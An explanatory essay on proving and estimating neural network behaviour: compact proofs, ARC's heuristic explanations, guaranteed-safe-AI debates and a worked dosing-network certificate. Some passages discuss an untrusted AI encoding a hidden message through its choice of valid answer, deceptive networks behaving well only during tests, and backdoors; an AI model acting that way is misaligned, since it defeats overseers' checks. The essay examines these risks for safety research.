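Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention table, which is a product of several smaller tables of weights. Replacing the whole product with a single list causes only a small error. They wanted to simplify each smaller table separately to avoid multiplying them together. But when they assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing. They call such errors structureless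 because they know of no pattern that would explain why the errors cancel. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists.

This obstacle is likely to get worse in larger networks, where errors pass through many layers. Gross suggested two ways around it to Filan. If the noise does nothing useful, further training might remove it. If it comes from parts that do useful work elsewhere, one might rearrange the network so that those parts interfere predictably. For example, randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for 1,000 directions requires checking 499,500 pairs. If the directions were chosen by a rule, a general proof could cover every pair without checking each one. Both remedies change the network, so the resulting proof would be about the new network and not the one people wanted to understand.

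### Modular addition and permutations

The network that finds the largest number has no ReLU layers, which make up much of a typical transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one such layer of 512 units. This network adds two numbers and wraps around to 0 at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had worked out most of how the network adds two numbers. It represents each number as a point on a circle and takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two points' angles, so the network still has to double it. They knew that the ReLU layer doubled the angle because they had run it on every input, but they didn't know how it did so.

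Yip and colleagues found that each unit works out the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral. Write s for the angle of half the sum and t for the angle of a possible answer. Then

∫ pos(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

where φ runs once around the circle and pos is the ReLU operation. The right-hand side is largest when t = 2s, which is the correct answer.

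To test this account, Yip and colleagues calculated how far the rectangles could be from the integral, without running the network on all 59² = 3,481 inputs. For the four frequencies that their main network uses, they proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Some rectangles are too tall and others too short, and they had no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel. They then trained 150 more networks. Among the 100 networks whose units matched the expected pattern most closely, the actual errors were small for 295 of 358 frequencies, and the median bound for these was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive method. So the integral helps to bound the error, but the proof accounts for only part of what makes the approximation good.

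*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 inputs. According to one earlier account, each unit responds to cosets, which are families of rearrangements such as all those that move the first object to third place. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account, in which the network represents rearrangements by their effect on a small set of evenly spaced points.

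Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run shows by how much the right answer wins on every input. The program then limits how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 in the ideal network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. (Wu and colleagues leave rounding errors out of the calculation.)

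Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The average bound over all the networks was only 50.4 per cent, because nearly half got a bound of 0. They found that many of these networks worked differently from how the explanation describes, and that some, for instance, lacked units it requires. The bound averaged 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks in which they found no such difference.

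A proof based on the coset account gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network. This doesn't refute the account, which is correct but leaves many weights unspecified, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for them. They say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but a poor bound is not strong evidence against one. The proofs were still more informative than a popular alternative, in which researchers alter parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Such alterations had seemed to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues made them in a network where the account could not be right, the results still seemed to support it.

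### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doubts that proof is the right goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside their paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question.

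It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. About a tenth of the known decimal digits of π are 0, for example, and hardly anyone doubts that this continues, but nobody has proved it. People believe it because they know of no reason why any digit should be more common than the others.

ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic. Its researchers start from a presumption of independence, which means they treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In the earlier example, the two units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Each is positive for half the inputs, so the first estimate is that both are positive for a quarter of them. Once someone points out that the units receive the same x with opposite signs, the estimate drops to 0. A proof could not have contained the first estimate. ARC calls an argument like this a heuristic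 explanation, and accepts that new information can overturn it.

This differs from drawing a sample and assuming that the rest is similar. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). If 56 numbers in a random sample of 100 do, the usual estimate is 56 per cent. ARC's method starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. The sample then replaces the guesses for only those 100 numbers, so the overall estimate stays within a hundred-millionth of 50 per cent.

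According to the same post, the presumption that the numbers are unrelated was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. More exactly, the hypothesis implies that the imbalance between even and odd grows at most slightly faster than it would for coin tosses. Mathematicians have studied these numbers for more than a century, but nobody has comparable experience with the internals of trained networks.

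For the networks that find the largest of several numbers, ARC estimated accuracy by approximating the errors that Gross and colleagues had to bound. These estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but they come with no guarantee.

### Surprise accounting

To judge explanations without proof, ARC measures how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and adds the amount of coincidence that the explanation itself relies on. Both amounts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

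ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs true for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations.

- With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that came up heads, so the total is 256 bits.
- Suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate gives true three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so each output now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107 bits.
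- Next, someone notices that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern in 15 places. This costs another 15 bits and makes a true output only slightly more likely. The total hardly changes.
- Finally, someone notices that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. There are seven such pairs, which cost 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always true. Nothing is left to explain, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

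Continuing with an explanation that hardly improves the total can be worthwhile, as in the third step, because the last step needed the pattern of NOT gates. Surprise accounting also gives credit to the explanation about the OR gate, even though, unlike the final explanation, it is not a proof. It can also show when to stop looking for patterns. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation, so there was no further pattern to find.

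Nobody has such a record of how the pattern arose in a trained network, and it is less obvious what should count as one coincidence. Without an agreed way of counting, two people could count different numbers of coincidences for the same explanation.

### Estimating a network's average output without running it

ARC's best evidence for its approach so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies untrained networks with random weights, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs.

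A single unit gives a simple example of how to calculate an average output without running the network on sample inputs. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3x + 4y then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula gives the average after ReLU as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

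The next layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU units don't follow a bell curve and are related to one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe these outputs with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second measure how the outputs vary separately and together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before and ignores those above a chosen order. Leaving out the higher cumulants is a presumption of independence, because it amounts to presuming that the units have no more complicated relationship.

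Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the computation required by their best method grows more slowly than that required by sampling, by a factor equal to the number of units per layer. The proof applies to networks with polynomial operations in place of ReLU. In experiments with 256 ReLU units per layer, the mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The current code spends most of its running time on overhead that the count of arithmetic operations excludes.

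The method did especially well on rare events. A sample of 5,695 inputs gives little information about an event that happens once in 570,000. With about the same amount of compute, the new method estimated probabilities that small with a typical error of under 30 per cent. ARC is most interested in such estimates because a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to turn up in any test. But Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could measure the method's errors only because they also ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. For much rarer events no such check is possible, so people would have to trust the method.

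### Whether a short proof is an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges methods for interpreting networks by explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another. Compact proofs do well by this standard because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, a more precise explanation allows a tighter bound, and a bound above 0 generally requires an account of what causes the behaviour.

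The score also depends on how good the prover is at algebra. Bounding the parts of a sum separately gives a loose result, as it did for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding each. In the proof that groups small numbers, this raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of arithmetic and the same number of unexplained dimensions. Knowing the mechanism helped them see where the trick would work, but the trick didn't make the explanation more complete. Two explanations may therefore have different bounds only because someone put more effort into one of the proofs.

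Average accuracy can also hide errors on the inputs people care about most. An accuracy bound of 95.3 per cent allows up to about 787,000 errors on the 16,777,216 inputs, although the average network makes only about 13,000. Filan raised this concern, and Gross replied that the same proofs can give more weight to any group of inputs, though the bounds might become much worse.

Still, a short proof with a tight bound is hard to get by accident. The proofs that Wu and colleagues attempted for rearrangements failed on networks that had passed earlier tests, and the failures led them to find differences in how those networks worked. A short proof with a tight bound is better evidence of understanding than a satisfying story about a network, even if the bound is a poor way to rank two explanations that both succeed.

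### Whether anyone has to read the explanation

So far, people have found the mechanisms and written the general arguments behind compact proofs, but both jobs could be automated. A proof assistant could check the general argument, and Gross hopes AI systems will find the explanations. OpenAI has used a language model to label another model's neurons, but Gross points out that it is hard to tell how far to trust such labels. If an AI system had to produce a proof instead, people could grade the proof by its length and the tightness of its bound without reading it.

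In March 2025, Gross described a way to automate much of this using a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the activity in all the layers of a larger network as combinations of a few features. The proof would include this description for every item in a dataset, use it to predict the larger network's accuracy, and bound the error in the description. Bounding the error separately for each item would save no computation, so the method works only if the effects of the features roughly add up. The project was still under way.

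ARC also intends to find explanations automatically, by adjusting them step by step to reduce the total surprise, much as training adjusts a network. The result could be a table of cumulants or a list of millions of numbers that would mean nothing to a reader. It would probably explain nothing on Steiner's or Lange's account of mathematical explanation, but ARC would still count it as a success if it predicted how the network behaves on new inputs.

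Omissions matter a great deal in an explanation that nobody reads. A compact proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out, so an omission lowers the bound. A heuristic estimate treats whatever it leaves out as unexceptional, so it may miss a harmful mechanism entirely. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related problem that a network's plan to deceive people might have no effect on its performance in training, so nothing would lead a search for the best explanation of that performance to include it. ARC hopes to deal with hidden structure by watching the network throughout training and recording each pattern as it forms, though it has not yet shown that this works. The method might also help with weights that someone has deliberately scrambled, which no practical analysis of the finished network may be able to untangle.

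### How far the methods have scaled

Compact proofs have covered very large sets of inputs, but only for tiny networks. All the networks described here have a single layer of attention or ReLU units and do an exact mathematical task. Standard verifiers can handle far larger networks but check only small regions around particular inputs, whereas Gross and colleagues bound accuracy over every possible input. Nobody has published a compact proof for a language model of practical size. Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to proofs for larger models, but that the proofs were very hard to get.

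ARC's estimates have worked on larger networks, with about 330,000 weights for those with four hidden layers, but those networks were untrained. Training creates the kind of relationships that the method assumes are absent. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that, on trained transformers with one to four layers, methods that used the weights estimated the probabilities of rare events better than simple sampling did, but the best methods that only ran the network did better still.

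The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd have set up a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The organizers call the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard". According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

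Nobody can currently analyse GPT-5.6's weights to predict how often it will solve a given type of mathematics problem. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director thinks it very likely that an explanation exists. Finding one depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the networks were to train, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

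## What carries over from theorems to neural networks

A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof with millions of lines, regardless of who or what wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made this the basis of a plan for controlling advanced AI. AI systems would write programs, along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, but would not help write the checker. Their example is the 300-line Python checker for the proof system Metamath.

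This part of the mathematical precedent applies directly to neural networks, and Marabou's certificates already work this way. It may be even more useful here than in mathematics, where people seldom have to worry that a proof's author is trying to deceive them. An AI system might try to, but a correct checker would still reject its false proofs.

But an untrusted author can also do harm by choosing among valid answers. Suppose people ask an AI system for a delivery schedule that obeys certain safety rules, and 1,024 schedules qualify. The system could send an accomplice a ten-bit message through its choice of schedule, and the proof for whichever schedule it chose would still pass the check. Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*) suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one possible, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. Most practical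 problems have many acceptable answers, so people would have to add a rule for choosing among them, which makes the proof harder.

### Stating what "harmless" means

The four-colour theorem can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has a formal statement of "honest" or "harmless". Mathematicians sometimes formalize a theorem wrongly, but they usually agree on what it was supposed to mean.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for formal guarantees and acknowledges this difficulty. For example, a formal requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice would need a very detailed description of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to work out from its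 weights what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Honesty is no easier. A rule that every sentence must be true would require a way to settle the truth of any sentence, and would still allow misleading answers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context.

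A simpler property can stand in for the one people care about, but a system may have the first without the second. For example, it is easy to specify that a chatbot never uses the word "poison", but such a chatbot would be bad at first aid and could still give dangerous advice in other words. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the difference between the two properties tends to matter most when a capable system optimizes for the simpler one.

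The problem arises even when only software is involved. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet and triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The programmers could prove that the program does what they intended, but to prove that it never harms another system, they would need a description of every system it might reach, including bugs nobody has found.

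Defenders of formal guarantees reply that many useful properties are easier to state. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of one part can also help. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a specification for a self-driving car can require it to keep a certain distance from people.

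Ammann argues that securing power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure in this way would limit the damage that any AI system could do. This is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but it doesn't answer the original question about chatbots. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety seems intractable.

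### Lasting theorems and changing networks

A proved theorem stays proved, but a certificate covers one fixed set of weights and a stated set of inputs, so a developer who retrains the network needs a new certificate. De Millo and colleagues raised the same problem with program proofs in 1979. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that people can reuse the specification and the verification methods, so each new system should take less work to verify. That is reasonable if a program can generate the new certificate, but today's verifiers still fail on many problems involving small transformers.

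Mathematicians can also spend years looking for the mistakes or the ideas in a proof, while a company may replace an AI model within months. The shorter time is less of a problem for certificates than for explanations, since a certificate can be useful even if nobody understands it.

An explanation of a network may still hold when the network is retrained, though. Gross and colleagues found a mechanism in one small network that also appeared in the copies they trained from other starting points, so they only had to recalculate the bound for each copy. Nobody knows how often explanations of large models would still hold after retraining.

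### Claims that need a model of the world

The four-colour theorem can be proved without measuring anything, and so can some claims about networks, such as that a collision-avoidance network advises a left turn for every input in a certain region. Preventing collisions, however, also depends on the wind, the pilots and how quickly the aircraft turn. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore combine a specification and a verifier with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

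Dickson illustrates the size of this "if" with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality.

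Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This accounts for error fairly, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99 per cent over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

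Critics and defenders also disagree about how detailed a model has to be. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells and show that none can get the virus inside.

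Ammann is right that ruling out infection takes much less than predicting an illness. But Ammann admits that the method is too hard for now and would reject some useful gene therapies. The method also covers only one way to cause harm. As Dickson notes, someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of ways each person might behave, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A set that is too narrow may leave out what someone actually does. But if the set includes every possible reaction to a message, almost any message could lead to harm, and it may be possible to prove safety only for a chatbot that never answers.

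Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a safer backup if the world stopped matching the model. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking it, despite another commenter's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### The case for guarantees

The best argument for formal guarantees is that a proof can cover every input, including those no tester thought of, whereas testing can miss failures that an adversary would find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a network that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger, and a deceptive AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

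Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that provable safety is the only path to controlling advanced AI. They rely partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct for a fully described computer, since one could in principle check every state. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store, so people may lack a proof even when there is no flaw for an adversary to exploit.

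Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade through a better theoretical understanding of engineering. This example supports the search for explanations at least as much as the search for certificates, because engineers learned why bridges collapse.

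Scale is the most immediate obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs about exact numbers don't describe the rounded arithmetic such models use. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree about the size and messiness of networks, and they expect that most powerful systems with proofs won't be neural networks. A network would discover a method, and AI tools would turn it into ordinary code that people can verify. Omohundro also replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be verifiable. Hales drew much the same lesson from Flyspeck.

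In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes a toy example in which an automated procedure extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as a Python program. Tegmark's team then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark also reports that AI systems writing code and proofs together succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The much larger Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that finding proofs is no longer the main difficulty.

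It is less clear how much of what a network does can become readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary software to remain worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still want to use unverified networks.

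Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing some of these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would verify each output before letting it through. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, cancelled a plan to develop specialized AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills.

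By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that plan into tools for modelling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The change brings ARIA's programme closer to properties that people already know how to specify. ARIA attributes the change to fast AI progress and slow politics, so it is not evidence that broader guarantees are impossible.

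### A certificate for a rare forbidden output

Here is a network small enough to certify by hand. It takes two measurements, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and recommends a dose of some drug:

dose = 4x + 4y + 500 × pos(x + y − 1.98).

As before, pos replaces negative numbers with 0. Any dose above 8 is forbidden. Suppose x and y are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The claim is that the probability of a forbidden dose is at most 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The certificate divides the possible inputs into three regions.

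| Region | What the checker confirms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.98 | x + y ≤ 1.98, so the last term is 0 and the dose is at most 7.92 | 0.98 |
| x > 0.98 and y ≤ 0.98 | The same | 0.0196 |
| x > 0.98 and y > 0.98 | Nothing, so every input counts as a failure | 0.0004 |

The checker also confirms that the regions cover every input and that their probabilities are right. Forbidden doses can occur only in the last region, which proves the claim. The true probability of a forbidden dose is about 0.0002, which is lower than the region's probability because some inputs in the region are safe.

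Dalrymple and colleagues rank guarantees from 0 to 10. A proved upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof that people can also read is level 10. This certificate is short enough for level 10, but one for a realistic network might have millions of regions. For a language model, the forbidden output could be a password the model is supposed to keep secret, which is easy to specify. The input distribution would be harder to specify, since nobody has a formula for what people will type.

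Someone who accepts the certificate knows that this function, with these weights and this distribution, gives a forbidden dose at most once in 2,500 inputs on average. The certificate doesn't establish whether real patients fit the distribution. If x and y were always equal, the probability of a forbidden dose would be about 1 in 100, or 25 times the certified limit. Someone who could choose the inputs could set both to 1 and get a dose of 18 every time.

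They also need a reason to believe that the certified network is the one in use. Dickson notes that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is responding. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks tied to secure hardware, but in the 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI, this is still a problem to work on.

A mechanistic explanation of the network would be that the first two terms calculate the dose and the third adds a large amount when x + y is above 1.98. Anyone who knows this can predict the failures under any distribution and repair the network by deleting the third term. The dose then never exceeds 8, and nothing changes for inputs where x + y is at most 1.98. In this small example, a reader could guess the explanation from the last region, but a list of millions of regions might give no hint of it. Without an explanation, one could still block any dose above 8 after the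 network produces it. That works because a forbidden dose is easy to recognise, whereas harmful advice is often hard to recognise.

Ordinary testing could support nearly the same claim. If the probability of a forbidden dose were 0.0004 or higher, 7,500 random inputs would all pass no more than about 5 per cent of the time. But establishing a limit of one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, so a proof would be much more valuable there.

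When proof and testing are both impractical, a heuristic estimate may be the only option. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of counting the primes in a certain range of enormous numbers. One can confidently estimate that there are about 1,000, but it may be infeasible to prove even that there are between 500 and 2,000.

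Such estimates can also fail completely. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as unrelated implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. The only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An estimate for the dosing network could contain a similar oversight, whereas the certificate rules one out for the stated distribution.

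### What each view of proof implies about the certificate

Tymoczko would not object to the certificate with three regions, since anyone can survey it. With a million regions, he would say that belief in the limit rests partly on an experiment, because it depends on evidence that the checker works. This matters less for the dosing network than it did for the four-colour theorem, because anyone who uses the certificate to decide whether the network is safe for patients already needs evidence about the patients, however short the proof is.

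If computer checking gives ordinary mathematical knowledge, a person can know that the limit of 0.0004 holds even if nobody has read the regions. But this knowledge is about a function and a distribution. It doesn't establish that the drug is safe, just as verifying Perseverance's software didn't establish that the rover would land.

De Millo and colleagues would expect nobody to read, simplify or reuse a million-region certificate, and would therefore see no good reason to believe it. As with the Navier–Stokes result, this view underrates what a reliable checker can establish. Their doubts about specifications matter more here than in mathematics. Number theorists had used the zeta function for well over a century before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a faulty definition would have been easy to notice. A new formal definition of harm would have no such history, but people could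 build one by applying the definition to many networks and looking for cases it gets wrong. Ammann's 2026 plan includes tools for such work because, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to read.
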